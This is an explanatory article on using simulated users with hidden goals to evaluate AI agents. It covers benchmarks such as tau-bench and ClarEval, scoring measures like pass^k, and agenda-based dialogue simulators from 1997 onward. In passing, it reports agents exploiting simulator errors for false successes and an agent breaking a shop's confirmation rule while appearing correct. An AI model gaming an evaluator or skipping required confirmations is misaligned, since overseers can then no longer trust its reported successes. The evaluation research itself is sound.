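# Simulated users with hidden intents as ground truth for ambiguous agent tasks

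## Why experimenters give a simulated user a private goal

Experimenters use simulated users with hidden intents to test AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system, a database or a web browser. The simulated user is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the person who gave the task. Its hidden intent is a goal, preference or detail that the agent does not get at the start. The experimenters know this intent, so they can check the agent's finished work against it. Dialogue researchers built simulated users long before language models could play the part, and since 2024 the method has spread to tests of agents in customer service, programming and office work.

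Giving a simulated user a private goal deals with the difficulty of scoring an agent's response to a vague request. Suppose a manager tells an agent to "clean up the customer report". One agent deletes duplicate rows, corrects misspelt names and leaves the rest of the spreadsheet alone. Another drops most of the columns, including addresses, sorts the customers by revenue and adds a chart. Both have done what the manager asked, but the second file is useless if she wanted a mailing list, and the first needs much more work if she wanted something to show the board. A scorer who has only the request and the two files must judge mostly by taste.

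*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested such scorers on 1,881 vague questions from five collections then used to compare chatbots. Language models picked the better of two answers to each question, and people did the same for a sample. The judges saw either the question alone or the question with invented facts about the asker, such as that a person asking whether coffee is healthy has high blood pressure. In one comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash had both answered without these facts. The language-model judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash by 53 to 39 percent when they saw only the question, but preferred GPT-4o by 54 to 46 percent when they also saw the facts. The human judges leaned towards Gemini 1.5 Flash both times. Across three pairs of models and two ways of supplying the facts, agreement among the language-model judges rose in all six comparisons,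 by about 3 to 11 points, while the rise among people was statistically significant in only one. These figures are for 2024 models and are out of date, but the cause is more general. A judge who does not know the asker's circumstances has to assume some, and different judges assume different ones.

Experimenters could ask the person who made the request, but with real people that is slow and expensive. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, add that nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, because people learn from the first run and behave differently in the second. A simulated user starts afresh in every run. Balog and Zhai define user simulation broadly, as building a program that can produce every action a given user may take when attempting a given task with a given system. In tests with hidden intents, the range of actions is usually much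 narrower. The simulated user mostly answers questions, and what it knows matters more than how it phrases its answers.

### The parts of the set-up

For the customer report, the experimenters would begin with a complete task: merge duplicate customers, keep the latest address for each, leave out closed accounts, and save a spreadsheet with three named columns. The agent receives only the visible request, "clean up the customer report". The simulated user holds the missing details, which are the hidden intent. If the agent asks whether closed accounts should stay in, the simulated user answers according to a disclosure rule, which sets when it reveals each detail. A common rule is to answer what the agent asks and volunteer nothing. When the agent hands in its file, a verifier can check it automatically, for example by comparing its rows with the expected ones. A judge, either a person or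 another language model, inspects the work and forms an opinion of it.

Verifiers and judges often reach different verdicts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares them on 2,160 episodes of τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with simulated customers. Agreement between the benchmark's own verifier and a language-model judge ranged from 68.3 percent of episodes (retail tasks, GPT-4.1) down to 48.8 percent (airline tasks, GPT-4.1 mini), which is about the rate expected from two coin tosses. The judge repeated its verdict 98 percent of the time when called again, so random variation in its verdicts does not explain the disagreement. That alone does not make the verifier right, since it only catches errors that someone wrote a check for. But a known intent gives experimenters a reference for checking the judge's verdict. This is close to sandwiching, an experiment in which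 non-experts supervise a capable model and experts, or a known answer, check the result.

A small system for making pictures shows how the parts fit together in practice. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, start from a very detailed description of an image. A language model splits it into separate details and gives each one an importance weight *w* between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the car red?". The system then hides some of the details, the important ones with higher probability, and another model rewrites the rest as a short, natural request. The agent questions a simulated user who has the whole description, and finally writes its own description *y* of what the user wants. A judge applies the checks for the hidden details, and the score is the share of hidden weight that the agent recovered:

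*u*(*y*) = Σ *w*ᵢ χᵢ(*y*) / Σ *w*ᵢ

Both sums run over the hidden details only, and χᵢ(*y*) is 1 if *y* passes the check for detail *i* and 0 otherwise. An agent that recovers a detail of weight 0.9 and misses one of weight 0.3 would score 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. With equal weights, which M R and colleagues used for their reported results, it would score 0.5.

### Writing a goal or deleting details

One way to get a hidden intent is to write it, as Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) did in *τ-bench*, a customer-service test and the predecessor of τ²-bench. GPT-4 plays each simulated customer from a paragraph of private instructions. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she prefers whatever saves her the most money, but she wants to hear both amounts.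 Under the shop's rules, the only correct change to the database is then the return of the bottle, and the agent must also tell her the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The verifier compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for the two numbers.

This kind of goal is called a planted intent, and the experimenters know the right outcome because they wrote the goal. Writing a goal with only one right outcome takes work. If the instructions don't say how Mei Davis prefers to pay, the simulated user may choose differently from run to run, and the final database will differ even if the agent made no mistake. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and rechecked the ones that nearly always failed. They also acknowledge that their verifier would pass an agent that returned the bottle without first getting the customer's confirmation,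 which the shop's rules require.

The other way is to take a benchmark task that already has a checkable answer and remove something the agent needs. The best-known examples of these underspecified variants are the shortened software bug reports in *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Experimenters don't need a new verifier, because the unit tests for the full bug report will run on whatever code the agent writes from the short one. But if the agent can guess the missing detail or find it in the files, the experimenters have hidden nothing. A shortened request may also be a complete task in its own right. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "find all users between 18 and 34" with the age range removed. An agent that then lists every user has followed the request but still fails the original check.

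*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) guards against guessing by testing every task twice. Reference models that cannot ask questions may pass the task at most 5 percent of the time, which shows that the hidden details are necessary. At least one model must pass close to 90 percent of the time when given all the details, which shows that little else prevents success.

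Some recent work takes the hidden intent from a real client. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 programming tasks from jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least US$4,000. GPT-6 Astra extracted a list of what each client turned out to want from recorded conversations between client and freelancer, and two reviewers cross-checked the resulting tasks. The agent gets an incomplete opening request, and a simulated client answers its questions from the full list.

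### Several readings or a missing fact

"Clean up the customer report" is vague because it has several valid readings. "Send the customer report to the new regional manager" has one reading, but an agent can't carry it out without knowing who the new manager is. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls the first kind of request ambiguous and the second underspecified, but not all papers use the terms this way. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when several interpretations fit it and the agent cannot tell which one the user means, which is nearly what others call ambiguity. Trinh and colleagues add contradictory instructions as a separate kind. Because the labels vary, readers have to check what each experiment removed or blurred.

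Agents' success rates depend on whether a task's goal is ambiguous or missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared 48 complete tasks, then rewrote each in six ways, making its goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or absent. In one task, the agent is told to count the lines of a file. With an ambiguous goal, it is told to produce a suitable summary, and with a missing goal, it is given the file's name but not told what to produce. They tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, the programs that feed a model its context and run its tools. On average, the models succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs with the complete task, 25.0 percent with an ambiguous goal and 12.5 percent with a missing one.

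Agents that stopped to ask received no reply in this experiment, which may help explain why a missing goal looks twice as bad as an ambiguous one. Huang and colleagues therefore made an estimate that gave each run that had asked the same system's average result on the complete task. In this estimate, results were better for missing goals (36.6 percent) than for ambiguous ones (31.6 percent), which suggests that agents asked more often when the goal was missing.

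When constraints were missing, by contrast, the agents finished 77.5 percent of the tasks but succeeded in none, because every finished run broke a rule that the request no longer mentioned. Success rises only to 3.2 percent under the same estimate. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* holds that ambiguity tends to be visible in a request, while nothing in the request shows that information is missing. That seems right for missing rules, but on these figures a missing goal is rather easy to notice.

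### Three conditions and three ways to report them

Most experiments with hidden intents compare up to three conditions. In the first, the agent receives the complete task. In the second, it receives a request with details missing and can't ask questions. In the third, it receives the same incomplete request but can question the simulated user. The drop in performance from the first condition to the second measures the effect of the missing details, and the rise from the second to the third measures how much asking questions helps.

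Experiments that allow an agent to ask questions differ in whether they require it to. Li and colleagues instruct their agents to clarify the critical details with the client before writing any code. Trinh and colleagues provide a tool for asking and let the agent decide whether to use it. In their database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90.7 percent with full information to 39.3 percent with the tool (counting a task as passed if one of three attempts succeeded). When asking is optional, a low score may mean that the agent never noticed that information was missing, whereas when asking is required, it is more likely to reflect poor questions or poor use of the answers.

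The same three success rates can also produce very different headlines. Take an invented agent that succeeds in 70 percent of tasks with full information, 40 percent with details hidden and no questions, and 60 percent with questions allowed. Its report could state any of the following:

- It reaches 86 percent of full performance (60/70).
- Questions improve its performance by 50 percent ((60 − 40)/40).
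- Questions recover 67 percent of the lost performance ((60 − 40)/(70 − 40)).

All three are correct. The table lists them alongside the two models that Li and colleagues ran in all three conditions. The shares of full performance and the relative improvements are calculated from the models' success rates in the same way.

| Agent | Full information | Hidden, no questions | Hidden, questions | Share of full performance | Relative improvement | Share of loss recovered |
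|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 40% | 60% | 86% | 50% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 6% | 49% | 65% | 717% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 39% | 55% | 680% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's relative improvement is fourteen times that of the invented agent, although it recovers slightly less of what it lost. Its relative improvement is so large because it started at only 6 percent. The share of full performance has the opposite bias, because it credits the agent with tasks it would have solved without asking. The invented agent is already at 57 percent of full performance before its first question. The share of the loss recovered is the fairest of the three measures when the loss is large. When the loss is small, chance can change the figure greatly. If an agent solved 70 percent of tasks with full information and 68 percent with details hidden, a single task in a hundred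 would move the figure by 50 points. Researchers do not always distinguish these measures. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report the same 80 percent, for the 2024 models Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, once as a share of full performance and once as a share of the gap.

### Two assumptions

Figures of this kind are informative about how agents work with people only if the simulated user behaves enough like a person. A simulated user that reveals the hidden detail unprompted makes the task too easy, and one that ends the conversation early makes it too hard. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that in such cases the agent no longer faces the intended interaction, even if its score stays the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes whether simulated users talk and act like people from whether they rate an agent's work as people would. According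 to *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), even a good score on existing tests of realism may not show that a simulated user is realistic enough. The paper's three sets of measures all failed to detect a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others.

The method also assumes that people have a definite intent before the work begins. Malaviya and colleagues observe that users leave things out both to save time and because they are unsure what they need. When users are unsure, there is no complete task for an experimenter to hide. The manager with the customer report may find out what she wanted only when she sees the chart. Simulated users can seldom discover their goal this way. The one in τ-bench ends the conversation only when it has what its instructions call for, and *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that it cannot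 decline the goal. Replacing simulated users with real people does not by itself remove the assumption. M R and colleagues tested their trained agent with 76 people and found that it brought them closer to the picture they wanted with fewer questions, but those people were trying to match a reference image, so their goal was fixed before they began.

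## Goal cards and agendas in dialogue research, 1997–2018

Simulated users with private goals come from research on spoken dialogue systems, the programs that took flight bookings or gave tourist information by voice. In these programs, a dialogue manager chooses what to say next by following a rule called its policy. The policy determines, for example, whether to ask for the destination and the date together or separately, and whether to read each answer back to the caller. Designers used to write policies by hand, but in the late 1990s some research groups began to let the dialogue manager learn one by trial and error. It gained points for a completed booking, lost a point for every turn, and gradually learned to choose the moves that led to high totals.

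Learning of this kind takes far more conversations than people can supply. In *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques for Reinforcement-Learning of Dialogue Management*, Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) put the number of combinations of dialogue state and system move at over 100,000 even for trivial problems, while the annotated collections of the time typically held about a thousand conversations. More recordings would not have been enough either, because a policy learned from them can only recombine moves that some earlier system had tried. If the recorded system always asked for the destination first, the recordings don't show how callers would have answered "Where and when do you want to fly?". Balog and Zhai describe the same limit for studies of search engines in live use, which cannot show how people would respond to a system that does not exist yet. A simulated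 user can answer any move, as many times as training requires.

### Callers without a goal

The first statistical user model, which Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini introduced in 1997, had no goal. It estimated from recorded conversations how often each user act *a*ᵤ followed each system act *a*ₛ, and sampled its answers from the probabilities *P*(*a*ᵤ | *a*ₛ). Because this "bigram" model considered only the last system act, it could ask for a flight from New York and then give New York as its destination. Levin and colleagues later restricted it to sensible pairs of question and answer, but its answers were still inconsistent from turn to turn. Scheffler and Young fixed this by adding an explicit goal, a table of slots (such as the destination) and their values. Pietquin then combined a goal table with Levin's model.

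In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues showed how much the choice among these models mattered in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. They trained the bigram model, Levin's model and Pietquin's model on the same 697 recorded travel bookings, and let a dialogue manager learn a flight-booking policy with each. A policy scored 25 points for each of four details it obtained (origin, destination, date and time) and 25 more for each one it confirmed, and lost one point for every system action. The policy learned with the bigram model scored 129.9 when tested on that model, above the 108.2 of the best hand-written system in the recordings, but only 62.9 on Pietquin's model. The policies learned with the two better models still did well on the bigram model.

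The bigram policy failed because in many states it only mentioned a detail in passing, to confirm it, and asked nothing. The bigram caller nearly always replied, because callers in the recordings had replied to turns like these. Pietquin's caller often said nothing, so the dialogue manager spent turn after turn waiting for a confirmation that did not come.

However, trying a policy on a second simulator cannot reveal a fault that both simulators share. All three learned policies opened by asking for all four details at once. On average they requested more than 90 percent of the missing details in each state, against 24 to 43 percent for the hand-written systems. Real callers tend to get lost or hang up when asked for so much at once, but none of the three user models allowed for that. Schatzmann and colleagues also checked the policies without a simulator, by testing whether the recorded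 conversations that most resembled a learned policy had earned higher scores. They found a correlation of 0.28 for the best of the three policies, which is weak support.

### The agenda and the goal

All of these models needed recorded conversations to learn from, or else somebody had to guess their probabilities. The builder of a new system usually has no recordings, and can't collect any until the system works. In 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, offered a simulator with so few parameters that a designer could set them by hand. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is here a dialogue manager that keeps probabilities for the different things the caller may have said or wanted, since it often mishears.)

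The simulated user's state *S* consists of an agenda *A* and a goal *G*, and the goal consists of constraints *C* and requests *R*:

*S* = (*A*, *G*),  *G* = (*C*, *R*)

The goal's constraints describe the venue the user wants, such as a central bar that serves beer. Its requests are what the user wants to find out about the venue, such as its phone number. The agenda is a stack of dialogue acts the user still has to perform. A dialogue act is the content of an utterance without its wording, for example inform(drinks = beer). At the start, the simulator draws a goal at random from the system's database. It turns each constraint into an "inform" act and each request into a "request" act, and puts a "bye" act at the bottom of the stack.

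The conversation then runs in a cycle. The user performs an act *a*ᵤ, which changes the state from *S* to *S*′, and the system answers with an act *a*ₘ, which changes it to *S*″. To produce its own act, the simulated user pops *n* items off the top of the agenda. If the agenda has *N* items and *A*[*N*] is the top one, then

*a*ᵤ[*i*] = *A*[*N* − *n* + *i*]  for *i* = 1, …, *n*

Only *n* is random here. Its distribution *P*(*n*) determines how much the simulated user says at a time and should favour small values. The remaining *N*′ = *N* − *n* items stay in place, and the goal does not change.

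The system's answer can change both parts of the state. The probability of the new state is the product of an agenda update and a goal update:

*P*(*S*″ | *a*ₘ, *S*′) = *P*(*A*″ | *a*ₘ, *A*′, *G*″) · *P*(*G*″ | *a*ₘ, *G*′)

The agenda update depends on the new goal *G*″, so the simulator has to settle the goal first. That step splits again, into requests and constraints:

*P*(*G*″ | *a*ₘ, *G*′) = *P*(*R*″ | *a*ₘ, *R*′, *C*″) · *P*(*C*″ | *a*ₘ, *R*′, *C*′)

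The simulator may add a constraint, change the value of an existing one, or leave the constraints alone. To keep the number of parameters small, the probabilities depend only on a few yes-or-no questions about the system's act, such as whether the system asks for one of the constraints. The simulator then fills each request slot with information from the system's act or leaves it unchanged, depending on whether that information fits the constraints. The slots are independent, so the probability for *R*″ is the product of the probabilities for each slot.

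The agenda update is a series of pushes. Each of the *M* items in the system's act puts one new act on top of the stack:

*P*(*A*″[*N*′+1 … *N*′+*M*] | *a*ₘ, *G*″) = ∏ *P*(*A*″[*N*′+*i*] | *a*ₘ[*i*], *G*″)

The product runs over *i* from 1 to *M*. When an item contradicts the goal, the new act may be a plain "no", a denial of the wrong value or a statement of the right one. Finally, the simulator deletes duplicates, empty acts and requests the system has already answered.

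One of the yes-or-no questions in the goal update is whether the system has reported that nothing in the database matches. If it has, the simulated user may insist on beer or, with a probability the designer chooses, replace "drinks = beer" with "don't care" and continue with the looser goal. The model has no similar way to drop a request, which can only be filled or stay open.

### A bar that serves beer

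Schatzmann and colleagues illustrate the model with a user who wants a central bar serving beer and asks for its name, address and phone number. The table shows the agenda before each of the user's five turns.

| User's turn | Agenda, top item first | Items popped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bar; beer; central; name?; address?; phone?; bye | bar; beer |
| 2 | no, beer; cheap; central; name?; address?; phone?; bye | no, beer |
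| 3 | yes; cheap; central; name?; address?; phone?; bye | yes; cheap; central |
| 4 | phone?; bye | phone? |
| 5 | bye | bye |

In the first turn *n* is 2, and the user asks for a bar serving beer. The system misunderstands this as "wine bar" and asks about the price range. The two items in its act trigger two pushes onto the agenda. Wine contradicts the goal, so the first push is a correction. The goal has no price constraint, so the simulator adds one, cheap, and pushes an act to report it. The correction is on top of the agenda and *n* is now 1, so the user only insists on beer and doesn't give the price range until the next turn.

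The system asks the user to confirm that it should look for a bar serving beer. This pushes a "yes" onto the agenda, and in the third turn the user pops three items at once, saying yes and asking for something cheap in the town centre. The system suggests Murphy's on Main Square. That fills the name and address slots, so the simulator deletes both requests from the agenda before the user makes them. The user asks for the phone number, gets it and says goodbye.

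An agenda also governs when the simulated user reveals details of its goal, and it does so less restrictively than most recent benchmarks. The user volunteers a few details in every turn, so a system that never asked a question would still receive most of the goal. Agendas are therefore better suited to testing whether a system understands and remembers what people tell it than whether it notices that something is missing.

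### Trials with people

Schatzmann and colleagues trained a dialogue manager on 60,000 conversations with this simulator, whose probabilities they had set by hand. They then tested the learned policy with 40 native and non-native English speakers, who held 160 conversations. Each task was to find a particular bar, hotel or restaurant in an invented town. Although the speech recogniser had a word error rate of 29.8 percent, the system recommended a venue that met all the constraints in 145 conversations, or 90.6 percent, after 5.59 turns on average.

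This was good evidence that a policy can learn from a simulated user and then work with people, which few had tested before. It was weaker evidence about the simulator itself, because the trial had no second policy for comparison. A simpler simulator or a handwritten policy might have done as well. The trial counted a conversation as a success once the system had named a suitable venue, even if the person never got the phone number. Every task had a solution, so the trial did not test the part of the model that loosens a goal when nothing matches.

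Schatzmann and Young tested the simulator's predictions more directly in 2009 by comparing two agenda-based simulators. One used rules that designers had refined over several months, and the other used probabilities drawn from the 160 conversations of the first trial. Recordings don't show agendas, so these probabilities had to be inferred, using a method from Schatzmann, Thomson and Young's *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*. Another 36 people then held 216 conversations with policies trained on the two simulators. A conversation earned 100 points, minus one per turn, if the system found the right venue and answered every request.

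With real people, the policy trained on the data-trained simulator scored 83 points and the one trained on the rule-based simulator scored 72. The simulations had ranked these two policies correctly, but their scores were far off. When recognition was nearly perfect, people averaged about 80 points across the policies tested, while the rule-based simulator had predicted about 95 and the data-trained one less than 60. The data-trained simulator had therefore produced the better policy despite predicting scores less accurately. The simulations also wrongly favoured a policy trained with artificial recognition errors over one trained without them. People did better with the latter on most measures, because recognition errors hindered real users much less than simulated ones. A simulated user that is good enough for training a policy may therefore not be good enough for measuring its performance,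 which is how today's agent benchmarks use simulated users.

One remedy was to fit more of the simulated user's behaviour to recordings, as Keizer, Gašić and colleagues did in *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation* (2010). They kept the hand-written rules but marked 23 points at which a user could reasonably do different things, such as accept a suitable venue or change the goal. To set the probability of each choice, they fed the system's side of 541 recorded conversations to the simulator, let it answer each turn many times, and counted which decisions led to the real user's answer.

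On 175 other conversations, the fitted simulator produced a mix of act types much closer to the real one than a simulator with hand-set probabilities did. The distance between the simulated and real distributions fell from 0.56 to 0.15, where 0 means that they are identical. The fitted simulator was no better at predicting what a particular user would do next. Both simulators had an *F*-score (a combined measure of how many predicted items were right and how many real ones were predicted) of about 40 percent. A version that always took the most likely decision reached 47 percent, but it lacked the variation of real users, and its mix of acts was further from the real one than that of any other version except one with uniform probabilities.

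Keizer and colleagues again found that, on both the hand-set and the fitted simulator, the policies trained on that simulator scored best. They expected policies trained on the fitted simulator to do better with real people but did not test this, so that simulator's closer match to recordings was only a promising sign.

### Goals on cards

Human participants in such trials need goals too. In Schatzmann and Young's trial, each person received written instructions for one of 13 tasks, listing the requirements for a venue and what to find out about it. Such a goal card serves the same purpose as the pair (*C*, *R*) for a simulated user. The experimenters had made sure that exactly one venue in the database matched each card.

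Outcomes had to be checked against the card. With the better policy, people thought they had completed their task in 97.2 percent of conversations, but by the card they had done so in only 87.5 percent. Some had not asked for everything on the card, and some had not noticed that the recommended venue was wrong. The difference shows that a user's satisfaction is an unreliable measure of whether the work is right. It also shows that people pursue an assigned goal less thoroughly than a program does, though they might have been more careful if they had been choosing a hotel for their own stay.

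Collectors of training data also used goal cards. Pairs of crowd workers wrote the conversations in MultiWOZ, a widely used 2018 dataset covering hotels, restaurants, trains and other services. One worker played the visitor and followed a written goal, while the other played the system and looked things up in a database. Each conversation is stored with its goal, so researchers can use the goal to check an automatic system's answers or give it to a simulated user.

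### Booking a film

By 2016 the agenda had become a standard tool that other groups could download. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) presented an agenda-based simulator for cinema tickets. Its goals have the same two parts under new names. The "inform slots" hold what the user already knows, and the "request slots" hold what the user wants to learn, which always includes the ticket itself. The 2007 simulator generated its goals from the system's database. Li and colleagues instead extracted theirs from 280 conversations collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, using either the user's first substantial turn or everything the user said. The simulator picks one of these goals at random for each conversation. Templates and a small neural network turned the simulator's acts into sentences, and an error model could delete or garble details before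 they reached the agent.

An agent succeeds if it books the right tickets and answers all of the user's questions within a set number of turns. In one example, the simulated user wants three tickets for *10 Cloverfield Lane* tomorrow, and asks which cinema is showing it and when. An agent with hand-written rules works through its own list of questions and books three tickets without telling the user the cinema or the time, so it fails. An agent trained by trial and error gives both before it books, and succeeds. Eight years later, τ-bench combined the same two checks, on what the agent did and what it told the customer.

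Li and colleagues treat impossible requests differently than the 2007 model does. If no showing in the database fits the user's constraints and the agent correctly reports this, the conversation still counts as a failure because the agent hasn't booked a ticket. They state that this hardly affects comparisons between algorithms, which seems right as long as every algorithm faces the same impossible goals. But the rule would be a misleading measure of an agent's work, because an agent that truthfully reports that no showing fits gets the same mark as one that books the wrong film.

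Writing the rules for such a simulator takes time and knowledge of the subject, and rules written for cinemas are of little use for hotels. Li and colleagues therefore saw promise in user models learned entirely from data, but warned that an agent could find and exploit a learned model's errors to achieve false successes, much as the bigram policy had done in 2005. Language models have since made it possible to simulate a user without a stack or hand-written rules, although ARGUS revived the agenda in 2026.

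## Language models take the user's part, from 2024

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer using instructions written as a paragraph of ordinary prose, with no agenda or update rules. Yao and colleagues have this customer talk to a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. The agent has a written policy on what the company allows and tools to read and change a database, which for the shop holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent never sees the customer's instructions and the customer never sees the database, so each learns what the other knows only through the conversation.

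The policy matters because customers ask for things that it forbids. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ-bench passenger who complains that the travel insurance on a reservation isn't showing. The agent finds no insurance. The airline does not add it after booking, so the agent changes nothing and transfers the case to a human. This is the right response, but an agent that gave up at the first message would have left the database in the same state. In another case from the paper, a passenger wants a cabin upgrade for up to $600. The agent books it without asking for confirmation, and no one asks until afterwards whether the $600 is for the upgrade alone or the whole trip. The price turns out to be within budget, so the result looks correct although the agent broke the rules. Yao and colleagues had acknowledged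 that their verifier can miss such failures.

### Success on every attempt

A customer-service agent that handles a request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday is of little use. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^*k*, the chance that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

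pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts scores 75 percent for *k* = 1, 54 percent for *k* = 2, 21 percent for *k* = 4 and nothing for *k* = 8. (The similar-looking pass@*k*, common in tests of programming, credits an agent with a task if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.) GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had a pass^8 below 25 percent on the retail tasks.

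The simulated customer words its messages differently in each attempt, so pass^*k* tests whether the agent can handle different conversations about the same goal. This test is valid only if all of those conversations should leave the database in the same state. Otherwise, a small gap in the customer's instructions could make a faultless agent look very unreliable. If Mei Davis's instructions didn't say which of two ways she pays, and the simulated user picked one at random, the agent would pass half its attempts and would pass four in a row only 6 percent of the time.

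Many real requests have several acceptable results. To meet the requirement, a task writer has to drop these requests or add preferences until only one result is left. This is why customers in τ-bench have firm views about what should happen if the shop can do only one of the things they want, which few people work out before they contact a shop.

### A customer with a phone

The simulated customer in τ-bench can only talk. τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shop and the airline and adds a telephone company's help desk, where the customer also has a simulated phone with 30 tools, half for reading its state and half for changing it. If airplane mode is on, the agent can't see or change that itself, so it has to get the customer to look at the status bar and then switch the setting off.

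As a result, some of the information the agent needs is on the phone and not in the customer's instructions. The simulated user can reveal little until the agent asks it to look. Barres and colleagues also let the simulated user use its tools only when the agent asks, so that it doesn't repair the phone on its own.

A program generates the tasks. Each small fault comes with separate functions to create it, repair it and test whether the phone works again. The program combines faults from 15 groups, taking at most one from each, and checks that the tests pass only after all the repairs. This produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The verifier runs only the tests and does not check the rest of the database, so any series of steps that restores the service will pass. This requirement is looser than a single correct end state. It suits a broken phone, since everyone agrees on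 what a working one is, but it would be harder to apply to a choice between two office chairs.

Guiding a customer was difficult in itself. On the telephone tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34 percent of attempts, o4-mini in 42 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 49 percent. Their success rates were about 20 percentage points higher when they could use the customer's tools themselves, with no customer involved. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have long overtaken them.

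Barres and colleagues also audited the simulated users. In τ-bench's retail tasks they found an error rate of 40 percent, including 12 percent that they classed as critical. In the telephone tasks the rates were 16 and 6 percent. They attribute the lower rates to the tools, which tie the customer's answers to the actual state of the phone. That is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also differ in how much the customer has to remember and decide, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. The retail error rate is a serious problem for pass^*k* in particular. If one conversation in eight contained a simulator error that made the agent fail, even a faultless agent would pass four attempts in a row only about 60 percent of the time.

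### When to reveal a detail

A simulated user has a natural reason not to mention a fact on its phone if it hasn't looked yet. But it knows its preferences from the start, such as wanting the cheapest chair, so the experimenters have to decide what the agent must do to learn them. This disclosure rule largely determines how hard the test is.

The simplest rule is a sentence in the simulated user's prompt. Deng and colleagues ran τ-bench with a simulated customer and told it to reveal information gradually, to invent nothing, and to say it doesn't remember when asked for something its instructions leave out. This produces natural conversations, but the prompt doesn't define "gradually", so the language model decides in each turn whether to answer a question and how fully. Two agents that ask the same question may therefore get different amounts of help.

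Li, Wu and Chang (2026) used fixed replies in *ClarEval* instead of letting a language model decide how the simulated user answers. They had GPT-4o write three vague versions of each of 750 short programming problems. One leaves out the goal, one leaves out constraints, and one replaces exact terms with loose ones, such as "organize" for "sort". For each vague version, they drew up a table that pairs triggers with replies, such as "sort order" with "Sort in descending order". If the agent's question contains a trigger, the simulated user gives the paired reply. Otherwise, it says that it has no specific requirements and that the agent should follow standard practice. The conversation ends when the agent writes its code, or after five turns.

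With such a table, the same question always gets the same answer, but the agent has to use the expected words. Li and colleagues checked the table on 200 turns from GPT-5 Coder and Claude Opus 4.1 against a language-model judge that matched questions by meaning. The table and the judge agreed on 96.5 percent of turns. Of the 89 questions that the judge considered valid, the table missed five, typically because the agent had used a figure of speech, such as "data hygiene" for null values. That is a low rate, but both agents were among the best in the test, and others may phrase their questions less predictably. A missed question wastes a turn and also misleads the agent, because the simulated user says it has no requirement when it does. An agent that believes this will write the wrong code.

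ClarEval instructed its agents to ask when a request was unclear. GPT-5 Coder obtained 95.1 percent of the missing requirements, after 1.49 turns on average, and Claude Opus 4.1 obtained 93.0 percent after 1.90. CodeLlama-70B looks almost as fast at 1.60 turns, but it obtained only 38.5 percent, and the average excludes requirements that an agent never found. Li and colleagues correct for this with a combined score in which a requirement found in turn *t* counts 1/log₂(*t* + 1) (1 in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third) and one never found counts 0. GPT-5 Coder scores 0.72 and CodeLlama-70B 0.28. Part of GPT-5 Coder's lead comes from putting several questions into one message, since the benchmark counts turns, not questions.

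### Five rules for a restaurant

VagueBench, a test from November 2026, combines a table with a language model. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, built it from 4,930 real requests to a commercial AI assistant, each with an average of about five details. In one version of a request they blur only what the user wants done. In the other they also remove most of the details. The simulated user, played by GLM-5.1, has the complete request and a list of what is missing, and follows five rules:

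- It reveals a detail only when the agent's question matches that detail in meaning.
- It meets any other question with a non-answer, such as "you decide for me".
- It never volunteers anything.
- It reveals each detail once, and the agent gets no further credit for asking again.
- If one question matches several details, it reveals all of them.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user types "Palo Alto Japanese food" but wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, at around $120 a person and ideally with a private room. The list gives ambience, seating and private rooms as the topics that should prompt the user to mention the private room. The table below shows how the user might respond about this preference under each of the three kinds of disclosure rule. The agent's questions are invented, and the replies are what each rule would be expected to produce.

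| Agent's question | Free prompt ("gradually") | Trigger table, as in ClarEval | Match in meaning, as in VagueBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you want a private room?" | Yes, a private room | Yes, a private room | Yes, a private room |
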